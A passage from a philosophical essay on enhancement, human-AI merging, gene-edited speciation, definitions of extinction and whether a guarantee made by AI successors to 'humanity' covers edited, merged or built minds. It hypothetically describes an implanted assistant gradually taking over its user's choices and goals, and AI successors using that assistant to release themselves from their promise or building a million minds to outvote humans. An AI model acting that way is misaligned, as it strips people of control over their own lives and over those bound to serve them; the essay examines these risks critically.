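A library fails the last condition, and a stranger's advice fails the second. Critics such as Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa reject the whole idea, arguing that being connected to a mental process doesn't make something part of it.

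The more common view is that a tool does a job for you, whereas an enhancement changes what you can do. A calculator gives you the right answer without making you better at multiplication. By this standard, a person could have an AI system wired into her brain and still only be using a tool.

Clark's second condition causes trouble when the device reasons instead of storing notes. Erler and Müller imagine Theodore, who always takes his AI adviser's advice on moral questions without hesitation. On the extended-mind thesis, one could say that when the adviser reasons, Theodore reasons. If he started checking the advice, the adviser would stop meeting the condition and would no longer be part of his mind. So its reasoning could count as his only if he stopped judging it for himself. Otto's trust in his notebook is easier to defend, since he wrote it himself and it does no reasoning.

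### An assistant that does more every decade

Suppose engineers learn to send an AI assistant's answers straight into the brain, and the founder gets an implant for this at forty. At first she asks it for names she has forgotten. After twenty years it drafts her arguments and chooses her meals and which trains she takes without asking her. After forty years it decides which friends she answers and how she votes.

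| Years with the assistant | Remembering it does | Reasoning it does | Choices it makes without asking her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% | none |
| 20 | 80% | 50% | 30% |
| 40 | 95% | 90% | 90% |
| 60 | 99% | 99% | 99% |

The founder's choices don't stop being hers just because the assistant does more than half the computing. The man with the Grok prototype chooses the task and the AI agent does nearly everything after that, but the choice is still his, just as a prime minister's decision is hers when officials do the work. The share of computing can also change when nothing important does. If engineers replaced the founder's assistant with a wasteful one that used a hundred times the computation to reach the same answers, her share would fall sharply, but she would make exactly the same choices.

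The ability to disconnect can be too strict a test or too lenient a one, although it looks like a better test and an inspector could check it easily. The man with ALS would lose his means of acting if someone unplugged him, but his instructions are still his own. Nobody can disconnect the left half of her own brain either. After sixty years, the founder may still have a switch but no longer be able to manage an ordinary day without the assistant, because unused abilities tend to waste away.

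Control over goals is the right test. The founder's choices are her own as long as a change in her mind would change what she and the assistant do together. If she decided to leave politics and grow vegetables, for example, the assistant would have to help her do that. Under this test, she doesn't lose control at any particular row of the table. She might keep it for all sixty years with a well-designed assistant, or could lose it in the first year with a bad one.

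A defender of the extended mind might say that the question makes no sense, because the assistant is part of the founder and its choices are hers, just as her habits are. But a person can disown a habit and try to break it, so the comparison holds only if the founder can do the same with the assistant.

Her control would be hard to measure. Suppose she and the assistant make 1,000 choices a month in year 60, and it asks her about ten of them. If she rejects one of the ten, and the ten are typical, she would also have rejected about 99 of the 990 she never saw. If she rejects none, the assistant may have learned her preferences, or her preferences may have shifted toward what it offers. Altman describes the second happening to him without an implant. He found the internet's algorithms very hard to resist and became "extremely addicted" until he made an effort to stop.

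She could disconnect for a month every few years and review the choices the assistant had made for her. So the switch is still valuable, because it lets her find out whose goals the two of them have been pursuing. She would have to start early, while she could still judge those choices without help.

The connection itself can also add something she did not mean. The speech implant gets 5.8% of words wrong, or about one in 17. OpenAI expects Merge Labs' interfaces to rely on AI that can "interpret intent" from limited and noisy signals. The AI has to guess more when the signal is weaker, and a fluent wrong guess is harder to notice than a garbled word.

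### Schneider's objection

Susan Schneider, who debated uploading with Chalmers, argues in her 2019 book *Artificial You* that the founder might keep full control and still not survive. Many people who want to merge, including Kurzweil, think a person is a pattern of information, so they don't mind what the pattern runs on. Schneider calls this patternism. But the purpose of merging is to change the pattern. If a person lasts only while her pattern stays the same, the merged being is somebody else. Otherwise, advocates need to explain how much the pattern can change before the person is gone, and Schneider thinks they haven't. People who merge could therefore die and be replaced by a more capable being. She adds that if microchips can't support consciousness, the parts of the brain responsible for it would have to stay.

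One reply to Schneider is that a person can survive any amount of change through an unbroken chain of psychological links. This works if the chain is what matters and the merger is slow, but it gives little support to a merger that takes only a few hours.

Clark's work suggests another reply, that people have been merging with pens, maps and notebooks for centuries and have survived. The extended-mind thesis still leaves Schneider's question open, because a device can be part of a person's mind without her survival depending on it. If someone stole Otto's notebook, Otto would lose much of what he knew, but he would not die.

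The best reply is that existing and currently planned implants add to the brain without replacing any of it. The founder's brain is still alive and presumably conscious. If surgeons removed the assistant after sixty years, she would be confused and forgetful, but people would still call her the founder. Schneider's objection becomes serious when technicians begin replacing the brain itself, and its strength then depends on the same disputes that uploading raises.

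Merging raises a problem that enhancement does not, because it combines two parties. Parfit considered two people who fuse into one. If one loves Wagner and votes socialist, and the other hates Wagner and votes conservative, the resulting person may be tone-deaf and have no fixed party. Each of the two is partly present in that person, and each has lost something. When one party does 99% of the reasoning, the compromise is unlikely to be even. An unbroken chain would not help the AI successors' case here, since it could connect the merged mind to the assistant as well as to the founder.

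### Who has the claim after a merger

The assistant doesn't acquire the founder's claim by being attached to her, any more than a lawyer who runs a client's affairs acquires the client's pension. As long as her goals direct the two of them, the claim is hers, and merging is one of the ways she has chosen to develop. If the assistant's goals take over, the AI successors will keep delivering energy in her name, but the assistant will use it for its own goals. She will still have her claim but will no longer benefit from it.

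If the claim belongs to the species, a merger doesn't affect it even in year 60, because the founder's body is still as human as ever. That is a reason to doubt that we care only about species membership. If the claim belongs to the culture, the assistant could carry on that culture by itself.

The greatest danger is that the merged pair might waive the claim, which only the founder has the right to do. If the AI successors supplied the assistant and set its goals, they could in effect be releasing themselves when the pair tells them the guarantee is no longer needed. They should not accept such a message unless the founder confirms it with the assistant switched off. If by then she can't understand the question, they owe her what they would owe someone with dementia, and nobody can release them from that duty on the assistant's word.

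## Families that edit their children and families that do not

The founder changed herself as an adult. Her neighbours could instead edit their children's genes before birth, and those children could edit the next generation a little further. After four hundred years everyone who signed the guarantee would be dead, and only descent would link the first generation to the last. The AI successors would have to decide whether a claim can pass down a family whose later members are a different species from the earlier ones. They would also have to decide what to do if some families refused to edit.

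### How editing could produce a new species

Biologists and philosophers disagree about what a species is. Rueda (2022), in *Genetic enhancement, human extinction, and the best interests of posthumanity*, finds that most definitions share three elements: ancestry, similarity of the genome and the ability to interbreed. The biological species concept is based mainly on the third. Horses and donkeys can mate, but biologists count them as two species because their offspring, mules, are nearly always sterile. An ecological definition is based instead on the place a population occupies in its environment.

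Ancestry alone could never show that the settlement's children had left *Homo sapiens*. They would descend from it either way, just as all humans descend from earlier species that were not human. Genetic similarity is a matter of degree, and nobody has fixed the percentage at which a species ends. Interbreeding is the clearest test.

Suppose that each generation of editing families makes the same three large changes to its children's chromosomes, adding to those it inherited. Suppose also that a couple can have healthy children only if they differ by fewer than ten such changes. (The numbers are invented.) A woman of the third edited generation differs from an unedited man by nine changes and can still have healthy children with him. Her edited daughter differs from unedited men by twelve and cannot have healthy children with any of them. At 25 years to a generation, the population has split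 within a century. Yet each edited generation differs from the one before by only three changes, so the two could have had healthy children together. In this way interbreeding resembles memory over a long life, where each stage connects to the one before but the last does not connect to the first.

Whether two groups can have children together has little to do with their abilities. Families could greatly improve their children's memory by using gene variants that some people already carry, and those children could still reproduce with anyone. Other families might rearrange their children's chromosomes to resist viruses, and those children might be unable to reproduce with equally intelligent neighbours. So becoming posthuman in Bostrom's sense, with abilities far beyond ours, is separate from becoming a new species, and either could happen without the other. A good enough clinic could also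 repair an embryo that would not otherwise have survived, in which case a couple's ability to have children would depend more on the clinic's skill than on their biological compatibility.

Rueda thinks enhancement could lead to speciation in the very long term. The changes would have to be radical and heritable, so that they accumulate across generations. One route he mentions is transgenesis, the insertion of genes from other animals, such as genes for superior physical abilities.

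Present techniques for choosing or editing children's genes are limited. In 2026, parents who conceive by in vitro fertilisation can pay for tests that estimate each embryo's genetic risk of common diseases, and some companies also predict height or intelligence. Selecting an embryo only chooses among combinations of genes the parents already carry. Thousands of variants affect a trait like intelligence, each very slightly, so the expected gain is small. Editing tools such as CRISPR-Cas9 can delete, replace or insert genes. Their best-known use on future children is still by the Chinese scientist He Jiankui, who announced in 2018 that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited to resist HIV. Editing can miss some of an embryo's cells or alter DNA in the wrong place, and many countries prohibit starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo.

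### Kinds of extinction

If every family in the settlement edited until no *Homo sapiens* remained, it would be natural to ask whether humanity had gone extinct. The word "humanity" has no agreed meaning, as Finneron-Burns points out in *'Humanity'*, so the philosopher Émile P. Torres distinguishes kinds of extinction. Torres (2023), in *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*, counts at least six and defines three:

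- Terminal extinction happens when *Homo sapiens* disappears for ever.
- Final extinction happens when *Homo sapiens* disappears for ever and leaves no successors.
- Normative extinction happens when there are successors but they lack something they ought to have, such as consciousness.

Another kind is phyletic extinction, in which a species gradually becomes another. Torres mentions it in a comment on Daily Nous' *What Do Philosophers Think About Human Extinction?*, where "terminal extinction" means dying out without successors. The 2023 article calls this final extinction. The table follows the 2023 article and treats the settlement's residents as the only humans alive.

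| What happens | Terminal | Final | Phyletic |
|---|---|---|---|
| A disease kills everyone | Yes | Yes | No |
| Every family edits, and all residents come to belong to a new species | Yes | No | Yes |
| Half the families become a new species, and the unedited line later dies out | Yes | No | No |
| Half the families become a new species, and both lines survive | No | No | No |

Whether any of these is also a normative extinction depends on what the survivors are like and what an observer thinks they should have.

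The disease and the universal editing both end the species, but they are open to different objections. Someone who objects to extinction because of the deaths, or because it would leave the future empty, has no complaint about the editing, since every resident lives a full life and has the children she wants. Only a person who values *Homo sapiens* for its own sake, or who thinks the new species worse, will regret it. In IEET's *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, Torres imagines natural selection turning us, over millions of years, into a species that is wiser, fitter and more altruistic than we have ever been. Anyone who equates existential catastrophe with the end of *Homo sapiens* must call that change an existential catastrophe.

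Torres doesn't conclude that terminal extinction is harmless. In the 2023 article, Torres accuses transhumanists and their allies of warning the public about "human extinction" while caring only about the final and normative kinds. On their definition, Torres writes, *Homo sapiens* could vanish without human extinction. One of Torres's examples is Toby Ord's remark that preserving humanity for ever as it is now might squander our legacy. That remark shows only that Ord wants people to be free to change, and he could also want some of them to stay as they are. But the warning about definitions is fair. If an AI successor promised to prevent "human extinction" and meant final extinction, the promise would not cover the survival of an unedited family.

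The words "for ever" also matter, because if the settlement kept a store of frozen, unedited embryos, someone could raise *Homo sapiens* again, and it would be hard to say the species was gone. AI successors who owed their duty only to the species might then claim to have met it by keeping the embryos frozen. Few people who want our species to last would be satisfied with that, which suggests they also want someone to be living a human life.

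It would help to know how philosophers in general judge such cases. The Daily Nous post invited professors and students to take an anonymous survey of roughly 50 questions, including whether extinction would be good or bad and what difference it would make if a new species replaced us. Torres's curriculum vitae, which lists publications into 2026, includes no paper that reports the results. The results might have been hard to interpret. One philosopher who commented on the post pointed out that the statement "A world without humanity would, all things considered, be good" could mean that such a world would be good in itself or better than a world with people in it. Another said that answering many of the questions honestly required predictions that nobody is qualified to make.

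### The argument that humanity should replace itself

The new species discussed so far would be a by-product of parents' choices, but Rueda examines an argument that people should aim to create one. He starts from the philosopher Julian Savulescu's Principle of Procreative Beneficence, which holds that parents who are going to have a child ought to have the one with the best prospects of a good life. This duty applies only to people who want children, but Rueda observes that humanity as a whole meets that condition, because most people want it to have descendants. If posthuman lives were the best available to those descendants, the principle would seem to require humanity to create posthumans.

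Rueda calls the result the Principle of the Best Interests of Posthumanity, a moral duty to direct enhancement towards a posthuman existence "substantially more valuable than its predecessors". The duty would fall on humanity collectively, like the duty to limit climate change. He distinguishes this principle from support for enhancement because it makes individuals healthier or cleverer. People who hold that view might accept a new species as a side effect without aiming at it. Those who regret the side effect could appeal to the doctrine of double effect, which sometimes permits a foreseen harm that nobody intends. Rueda thinks this defence looks weak to anyone who takes the distant future seriously, because the end of a species is too large a consequence to ignore.

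The principle leads towards extinction because impartial beneficence gives no preference to one's own kind. A classical utilitarian wants the largest total welfare, whoever enjoys it. Rueda supposes that a posthuman life contains twice the welfare of a human one, or two units to one. If the settlement's land supports 50,000 people and half of them are edited, each generation enjoys 75,000 units of welfare. If all of them are edited, it enjoys 100,000. Each unedited family takes up land on which an edited family would enjoy more welfare, so the utilitarian would prefer that the unedited have no successors of their own kind. Rueda calls this a collective self-sacrifice and says the principle would make it a duty, whereas most people would consider it admirable at most.

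Preference utilitarians, who aim to satisfy preferences, can object that posthumans who don't yet exist have no interests to serve, because nobody has preferences before existing. Rueda replies by citing the philosopher R. M. Hare, who held that an older kind of utilitarian should count the interest that possible happy people have in existing. The argument therefore depends on Hare's claim, which many philosophers reject.

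The case for replacement also depends on scarcity. If land and energy were unlimited, 50,000 edited people could live beside 25,000 unedited ones and produce 125,000 units in total, more than the edited people could alone. An impartial utilitarian would then have a reason to keep the unedited families. But Rueda says that partial replacement would not satisfy the principle, whose goal is complete substitution. If so, complete substitution needs further support, such as the view that a good life loses its value when a better one is possible. That view is much less plausible than impartial beneficence, and it would count equally against the posthumans as soon as something better than them became possible.

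### Rueda's objections

Rueda raises three objections to the principle, considers replies to each and concludes that the objections defeat it.

Rueda's replacement objection is that the transition would be dangerous. Posthumans would not appear all at once, and many people would refuse to take part. Unequal access to enhancement could create new hierarchies, and the two populations might try to dominate or destroy each other. A defender of the principle could reply that people can reduce some of these dangers, and that a world with both humans and posthumans might be better than one without posthumans. Rueda answers that a mixed world falls short of what the principle demands and would still require enhancement on an enormous scale. This is a good answer to someone who insists on complete replacement, but the defender has now proposed a milder and more attractive goal, and Rueda doesn't show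 that this goal is wrong.

The history of eugenics makes the objection stronger than Rueda claims. Bostrom (2005) recounts in *A History of Transhumanist Thought* that officials forcibly sterilised some 64,000 people, most of them mentally disabled, under American eugenics laws between 1907 and 1963. Particular families would have to carry out a duty that falls on humanity as a whole, and a government that took the duty seriously would be tempted to compel those who refused.

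The objection from intergenerational justice is that the burdens would fall on the generations before the posthumans. They would live through the social upheaval and give up other uses of the money, such as reducing poverty, and animals would suffer in the research. Defenders can reply that people on the way to posthumanity would benefit too, and that the welfare of posthumans might be great enough to outweigh all of this. Rueda responds that posthumans may never exist, because an asteroid or a nuclear war could end the project after people had made these sacrifices.

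Uncertainty alone may not defeat the defenders' case. Suppose that 50,000 residents in each of four generations gave up a tenth of their welfare, a loss of 20,000 units. If the project succeeded, ten posthuman generations of the same size would gain 500,000 units in total. Even with a one in ten chance of success, the expected gain would be 50,000 units, more than the loss, so someone who maximises expected welfare would go ahead. Rueda notes that many utilitarians distrust long shots of this kind, but his point about fairness is stronger, because the people who make the sacrifice are not the people who gain. That objection applies best to a crash programme. In the settlement, parents edit their children for the children's own sake, and no generation gives up much for a later one.

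The third objection, which Rueda calls the alignment problem, is that posthumans might not want what we would be giving them. He cites Agar's view that an experience that members of one species properly value may have no value for members of another. Bernal had similarly written in *The World, the Flesh & the Devil* that in achieving the future we want, "we become different; becoming different we desire something new". *Posthuman Life* goes further, arguing that we cannot anticipate at all how posthumans would assess the world, because we are not posthuman.

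Rueda considers two replies. The first is that people already improve the lives of animals whose experiences they don't share, so ignorance need not stop them from helping posthumans. He answers that scientists can study what existing animals prefer, whereas posthumans don't exist and might have stronger views about their own good than any animal. The second reply comes from Bostrom, who defends posthuman abilities because we already prize intelligence, health and long life. Rueda responds that if, as Bostrom suggests, we can no more picture posthuman life than a chimpanzee can picture ours, we can't be confident that posthumans would value having more of what we prize. They might even be dissatisfied with their lives and seek their own extinction in favour of something better still.

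This is the most serious of the three objections for anyone who claims to know what would be best for posthumans. It applies less to parents who want their children to have better memories, because a child is similar enough to her parents for them to guess what she will value. Rueda would prefer to expand people's abilities and let them choose their own good, although he admits that nobody knows which abilities posthumans would need. He also doesn't solve the problem that even families that reject the principle and allow only moderate enhancement might, over a very long time, produce a new species without meaning to.

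### When only some families edit

Nobody in the settlement has to follow Rueda's principle, and some families will not edit their children. Suppose that 25,000 residents belong to editing families and 25,000 do not, that both groups have just enough children to replace themselves, and that a child counts as unedited only if both parents are. The unedited line then shrinks whenever a member marries out. After sixteen generations, or four hundred years, about 21,300 unedited people are left if 1% marry out in each generation, about 11,000 if 5% do, and about 700 if 20% do. The line would end mainly through these marriages, without anyone having to die early or feel pressured.

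A barrier to interbreeding would stop this loss. The unedited families would therefore be safest from absorption once their neighbours had become a different species, which is an odd result for anyone who hopes to preserve the human species.

People who remain unenhanced might not be safe in other ways. Bernal's 1929 book, the source of Blackford's picture of a divided humanity, describes what could happen to them. Bernal expected scientists and those who thought like them, perhaps ten per cent of the world's population, to mechanise their bodies and settle in space. He gave something like this about an even chance of happening. He thought a split would be easier than changing everyone, since most people, given peace and plenty, would let the enthusiasts go. By the time the rest noticed that something terrifying had happened, it would be too late to act. Bernal's scientists would avoid the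 main difficulty in Rueda's replacement objection by leaving the unwilling alone.

The outcome would depend on how much room there was. If there was too little, Bernal wrote, the altered beings would have to reduce the number of unaltered humans "in self-defense" until they were no longer a serious inconvenience. If the altered beings had moved into space, unaltered humans could keep the earth. It might become "a human zoo", managed so cleverly that the inhabitants would not know anyone was observing and experimenting on them. Bernal suggested that this should please both sides, because the scientists would have their knowledge and the humanists their good life on earth.

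It would not fulfil the settlement's guarantee. The people in Bernal's zoo enjoy their bodies, practise the arts and keep their religions, so they would tell an inspector that they were content. But the settlement also guaranteed that they could develop as they chose. Bernal imagined rulers who keep the masses docile "under the appearance of perfect freedom", and people ruled this way don't choose how they develop, even if they never attempt anything that the rulers would prevent. The inspector would have to ask whether the unedited residents know who their neighbours are and what the neighbours are doing, and whether an unedited family could actually start editing, or leave, if it wanted to.

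Bernal also thought that no permanent split could occur as long as scientists kept recruiting from every part of society and kept feeling that they belonged to humanity. Scientists of his day did come from every part of society, and science needed more first-class minds than any small caste could supply. But he expected both obstacles to a split to weaken with time. The settlement could keep a similar route open by letting any child of an unedited family join the edited line later, as far as the technology allowed. That would keep unedited children from being trapped, but it would also shrink the unedited line, much as marriage does.

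### Which branch holds the claim

Both branches have humanity's claim if living persons hold it, and also if the line of descent holds it, since both descend from the founders in the same way. If culture holds it, the branch that keeps the founders' culture has the better case, though both might keep that culture. The claim belongs to the unedited branch alone only if the species holds it and the edited families have become a different species. Bernal noticed how easily people who have changed can conclude instead that the claim is theirs. He wrote that from one point of view the scientists would leave humanity behind, but from another "the humanity that counts" would move forward together and leave behind those "too stupid or too stubborn to change".

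The break-up of states offers two models. When the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, Russia took over its seat at the United Nations as the continuing state. After Czechoslovakia divided in 1993, the Czech Republic and Slovakia each joined as a new member, and they split most of the federal property roughly in proportion to population. An unedited family that claims the whole guarantee is asking the AI successors to follow the Soviet example, on the ground that it has stayed what the founders were.

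The best argument against this is that a child whose parents edited her embryo, unlike an adult who enhances herself, did not choose the change. If editing forfeited the claim, she would have lost it before birth through her parents' decision, and parents don't normally have the authority to give up a child's right to be left alone. The founder kept her claim although she had changed far more than most edited children would. It would be strange if an edited child had none, since she belongs to the same community and the guarantee was meant to cover those who came after its founders.

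A defender of the unedited branch could answer that the edited children lose nothing, because they never belonged to the species that the guarantee protected. This works only if the guarantee was meant for a species, but its text refers to humanity developing as it chooses. The founders might well have foreseen editing. They wrote no limit on it, and many of them would have welcomed the first changes, which were made to prevent inherited disease.

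Even if a settlement accepts both branches, it must still decide what each should receive. Suppose the edited families live for 400 years instead of 80 but have the same number of births a year as before. Their population would eventually grow from 25,000 to 125,000. If the unedited population stayed at 25,000, the edited would make up 83% of the settlement, and a resident's equal share of its original land would fall to a third of what it had been. If the AI successors had divided the land equally between the branches when they separated, as the Czechs and Slovaks divided their property, the edited families would have had to support their larger population on their own half. Such a division protects the unedited without treating the edited as outsiders. It would need a rule for mixed couples for as long as there were any, and the simplest would let their children choose which branch to live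 with.

### Whether enhanced people could have a higher moral status

Some defenders of enhancement would say that even if both branches have a claim, the claims are unequal. Moral status is the standing that makes a being's interests matter for its own sake. Most people think a mouse has some moral status and a human has more, and the usual explanation is that humans can reason, plan and hold one another responsible. If greater abilities explain the difference, a posthuman might stand as far above a human as a human does above a mouse.

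Savulescu comes close to this in a 2009 chapter on the moral status of enhanced beings, subtitled "What do we owe the gods?" He wrote that posthumans could have better and longer lives, which might give us grounds for creating them instead of prolonging our own species. In the passage that Rueda quotes, his point is how good the lives would be, which is separate from the status of the people who live them. A doctor with one dose of medicine might give it to a patient who will live another fifty years instead of one who will live five, without thinking that the second patient is a lesser being whom others may use for their own ends.

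Allen Buchanan, a philosopher who defends enhancement, argues that the status of persons is a threshold. Anyone who can give and respond to reasons, and can be held to account, is a person, and being better at these things doesn't make someone more of a person. Present practice fits this view. Isaac Newton reasoned far better than his servants, but his right not to be killed was no stronger than theirs. If Buchanan is right, an edited child and her unedited neighbour are equals once both pass the threshold, however much their abilities differ above it.

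The reply is that Newton and his servants were very close together compared with humans and posthumans. Nobody can rule out a further threshold above ours that we can't recognise, much as a mouse can't recognise what it lacks. But this gives the edited branch little to act on, because it would have to say which ability marks the higher threshold and why that ability should matter to someone who lacks it. Being quicker, healthier and longer-lived doesn't seem to be enough, since people already differ in these ways without differing in status.

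Suppose the settlement's energy failed and only enough remained to keep 500 people alive. If all residents had equal status, they could draw lots or compare how many years each person could still expect to live. If the edited families had higher status, they could take the energy as their due, and perhaps treat their neighbours as they now treat animals. But the edited families would have their own reason not to claim higher status. They would still be living under a guarantee from AI successors, and if superior abilities gave one being the right to overrule another's claim, any AI successor with greater abilities could overrule theirs.

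## A once-human mind and a built mind that are alike

By the year 400, the founder has improved herself step by step until nothing remains of her original body. A mind that the AI successors built last spring lives next door. The two have the same abilities and values, and music, grief and a good argument feel the same to both. Both ask the inspector for a share of the settlement's land and energy. The founder shows the inspector the guarantee. The built mind says that it is like the founder in every way that could matter, and asks why only she can invoke a promise made to "humanity".

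### Equal status and unequal claims

Two principles in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom and Yudkowsky, 2014) support giving the built mind the same moral status as the once-human one. The first, ontogeny non-discrimination, holds that a mind's origin is irrelevant to its moral status. Bostrom and Yudkowsky point out that even people who oppose human cloning generally accept that a cloned baby would have the same status as any other baby. The second principle holds that the material a mind is made of is also irrelevant. They think rejecting it is similar to racism, because silicon and carbon matter no more in themselves than skin colour does.

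Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza reach a similar conclusion in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*. They reason that if one being deserves more moral consideration than another, some relevant difference must explain it, and they propose that only psychological and social properties are directly relevant. We have supposed that our two minds have the same psychological properties. Their social properties differ at first, since the founder has friends she has known for three hundred years and the built mind has lived here for a few months. But the built mind can make friends, so this difference could not justify excluding it permanently.

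The two minds are equal in their intrinsic qualities, so it would be as wrong to torture or delete one as the other. But the AI successors may still owe them different things. An employer owes wages to the woman who did the work, not to a stranger with the same skills. Bostrom and Yudkowsky accept this, writing that parents have special duties to their own child that they would not have to another child exactly like it.

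They add that the creators of an artificial mind may have special duties to it for the same reason. Schwitzgebel and Garza go further, concluding that we would probably owe human-grade AI systems more than we owe human strangers. The AI successors built the newcomer and decided what it would be like, so they might well owe it energy and a decent life. But that duty would come from having made it, while their duty to the founder comes from a promise.

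In an ordinary year, a once-human mind and a built mind might receive identical shares, and it would not matter that the shares were owed under different duties. It would matter when the AI successors built more minds. If every built mind could invoke the guarantee, the AI successors could add 950,000 of them to the 50,000 residents. People of human origin would then hold 5% of the votes and 5% of the land, and the AI successors could say that humanity was using its settlement as it chose.

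### History and kinship

The founder's best evidence is historical, since she was at the signing and the AI successors gave their word to her. A newcomer exactly like her has no claim on that promise, just as a bank owes nothing on a perfect copy of its banknote. This would be true even if the builders had given the newcomer an invented memory of the signing, because the memory would be false, however vivid it was.

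An unbroken chain connects her to the woman who signed, and we don't usually think that a debt lapses because the creditor has changed. One might still object that her past has almost no effect on her now, since she may have kept only about 1% of her links to that woman. This objection is stronger against residents who never signed anything. An edited child born in the year 390 holds the claim, if she does, because she comes from the people who signed. For history to support her claim too, the founder's side must say what counts as coming from them.

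Kinship might supply an answer. Nina Panickssery's *Why I am not a successionist* opposes successionism, the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity. She agrees that it would be hard to justify a definition of value that counts only biological humans. She objects because she prefers her own kind, as she prefers her own family. She would not sterilise or kill her relatives to replace them with smarter, kinder and happier people, and she thinks successionists deny that she is allowed to feel this way.

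Her preference allows for much change. She accepts the process by which apes became humans, because it was gradual and had no moment of replacement. She contrasts it with a story in which chimpanzees raise llamas for meat, and the llamas grow clever and good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet. She might even accept uploading her family, if the uploads were faithful and lived full lives. She is unsure about editing herself, gene by gene, into her own remote descendant, but leans towards yes if she could reflect on each step and endorse it. By this standard the founder is still one of us and the built mind is a replacement, like the llamas, even though the two minds are now exactly alike.

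A commenter on the post objected that he also has an inborn preference for hurting people who oppose him, and works hard to set it aside. Being inborn doesn't make a preference a good one. Panickssery could reply that love of one's family does much less damage. She asks others only to agree that people may prefer their own relatives, not to prefer hers.

That concession matters in the settlement. Kinship depends on who feels it. A villager whose grandmother knew the founder may feel close to her, while a child who learned chess from the built mind may feel closer to it, and the founder herself may feel most at home among the AI successors. The AI successors will feel kinship too. If kinship decided who receives the land, they could give it to the built mind as their own kind, and nobody who had argued from kinship could object. Kinship explains why the founders wanted a guarantee, but it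 is a poor way to decide whom the guarantee covers, because the stronger party can also appeal to it.

### A mind formed from human writing

Suppose the AI successors had formed the newcomer from four centuries of the settlement's letters, songs, school essays and court records, much as today's language models learn from human writing. The newcomer could then say that it came from the founders too.

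The roboticist Hans Moravec called such beings "mind children" in the title of his 1988 book, *Mind Children*. Erler (2024), in *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, names Moravec and the computer scientist Marvin Minsky among those who suggested that it might be good for AI-based successors to replace humans, at least under certain conditions. The word "children" makes the idea attractive. People do not think less of an adopted child for having none of her parents' genes, and she gets an upbringing from them instead. The newcomer was brought up, in a sense, by everyone who wrote anything down in the settlement. It may know the first generation's songs by heart, whereas the founder has forgotten them. If humanity's claim rests on culture, the newcomer has a stronger case than the founder.

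Descent through writing is also hard to separate from descent through scanning. AI successors could make one mind from a complete scan of a person's brain, a second from an incomplete scan with the gaps filled from her diaries, a third from her diaries alone, and a fourth from everybody's diaries. People who count the upload as humanity's descendant because its mind came from a human mind will struggle to say where in this series descent stops.

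The two minds still differ in who decides what they are like. A scan carries over one person's aims and memories whether or not the technicians approve of them. When the AI successors form a mind from an archive, they choose which papers to use and which tendencies to encourage. The more they choose, the more the mind is their child rather than the settlement's.

Adoption also requires someone willing to adopt. Reading all of a family's letters does not make a stranger an heir, however well he understands them, but the family can adopt him. The settlement's residents could likewise admit the built mind as one of their own, and it would then be covered just as their children are. Because the residents would decide whom to admit, the AI successors could not fill the settlement by building uninvited minds. The built mind's likeness to the founder would be a good reason to admit it.

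### Three definitions of humanity

Writers on extinction define "humanity" in incompatible ways, so the inspector can't avoid these questions by looking the word up. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns collects several of the definitions in *‘Humanity’*.

Bostrom defines humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life" because, he says, the biological idea of a species may not match what we have reason to value. Ord says he talks about humans because they are the only beings we know of that respond to moral reasons, and that if we give rise to new kinds of moral agents, "humanity" should include them. Both definitions would include the built mind, but a brilliant AI system with no interest in right and wrong would belong to humanity only under Bostrom's definition.

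Torres (2025) points out in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* that, under Bostrom's definition, humanity would not have gone extinct if an AI system killed every member of *Homo sapiens*, because the system would itself be intelligent life from Earth. Bostrom can still object to that outcome. He and Yudkowsky count it as an existential risk if something drastically and permanently curtails the potential of Earth's intelligent life, and they would call it a disaster if what replaced us was nothing we'd regard as worthwhile. The breadth of Bostrom's definition is sensible in a theory about which futures would be a terrible loss.

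Bostrom's definition, intelligent life from Earth, works badly in a promise because it includes the AI successors. If the guarantee used that definition, the AI successors would have made it to a group that included themselves. They could keep it by looking after one another, and could claim a say in whether to waive it. Ord's definition has the same result if the AI successors are moral agents, which the puzzle assumes. The founders can't have meant the guarantee to work this way.

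Finneron-Burns defines humanity much more narrowly, as human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing. She reaches this definition through cases in which the species survives but something seems to have ended. In Last Man Standing, a catastrophe leaves perhaps one man and one woman, who can feed themselves and reproduce but can never rebuild the population. In The Stupid Virus, an infection destroys people's ability to reason, so nobody can use complex language, make art or do science. In Hell on Earth, every human life is wretched. The table compares her definition with the dictionary's and Bostrom's, assuming that Earth has no other intelligent life unless a case mentions it.

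| Has humanity ended? | All living members of *Homo sapiens* | Earth-originating intelligent life | Human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last Man Standing | No | No | Yes |
| The Stupid Virus | No | Yes | Yes |
| Hell on Earth | No | No | Yes |
| Everyone uploads | Yes | No | Yes |
| Conscious AI systems replace everyone | Yes | No | Yes |

Bostrom also regards a small population living miserably as an existential catastrophe, although humanity would still exist by his definition. The two writers therefore agree on several of these cases but disagree about the machines.

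### Why human bodies might matter

Finneron-Burns discusses the philosopher Johann Frick's view that humanity is valuable for its own sake. Frick thinks this value lies in capacities such as complex language, rational thought, responsiveness to moral reasons, art and a sense of history. He also imagines a world in which each generation starts from nothing, with no knowledge that any earlier one existed. He says the species would survive in that world, but much of what we mean by humanity would be lost.

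Frick has to answer the argument that if extinction is bad because it prevents happy lives, trillions of people living all at once would be as good as the same number spread over ages. He replies that valuing a thing for its own sake does not commit us to wanting more instances of it. Finneron-Burns thinks this is true of the Great Sphinx, which will stay if we leave it alone. But humans die, she argues, so anyone who wants humanity to last must want some new people. She compares humanity to a forest, which nobody can preserve without planting trees.

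We can also use her forest to picture the built mind. Suppose foresters replaced each dead tree with an artificial one that grew, gave shade and sheltered birds exactly as the old one had. Some visitors would say the forest was still there, and others would say the foresters had replaced it with something very like it. If Frick values humanity only for its capacities, it is hard to see how he could side with the second group.

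Finneron-Burns does side with them. She imagines that everyone has uploaded their mind into a robot, or that AI has become conscious. The machines do science, have a culture and feel emotions, and may live longer and more comfortably than we do. If humanity is defined by its capacities, it has survived. She suspects that many people would disagree and say they care about intelligence in human bodies and flourishing that humans enjoy. She admits that they would then have to explain why bodies matter apart from what people do with them. Including bodies in the definition of humanity doesn't remove the need for an explanation, since someone can still ask why they belong there.

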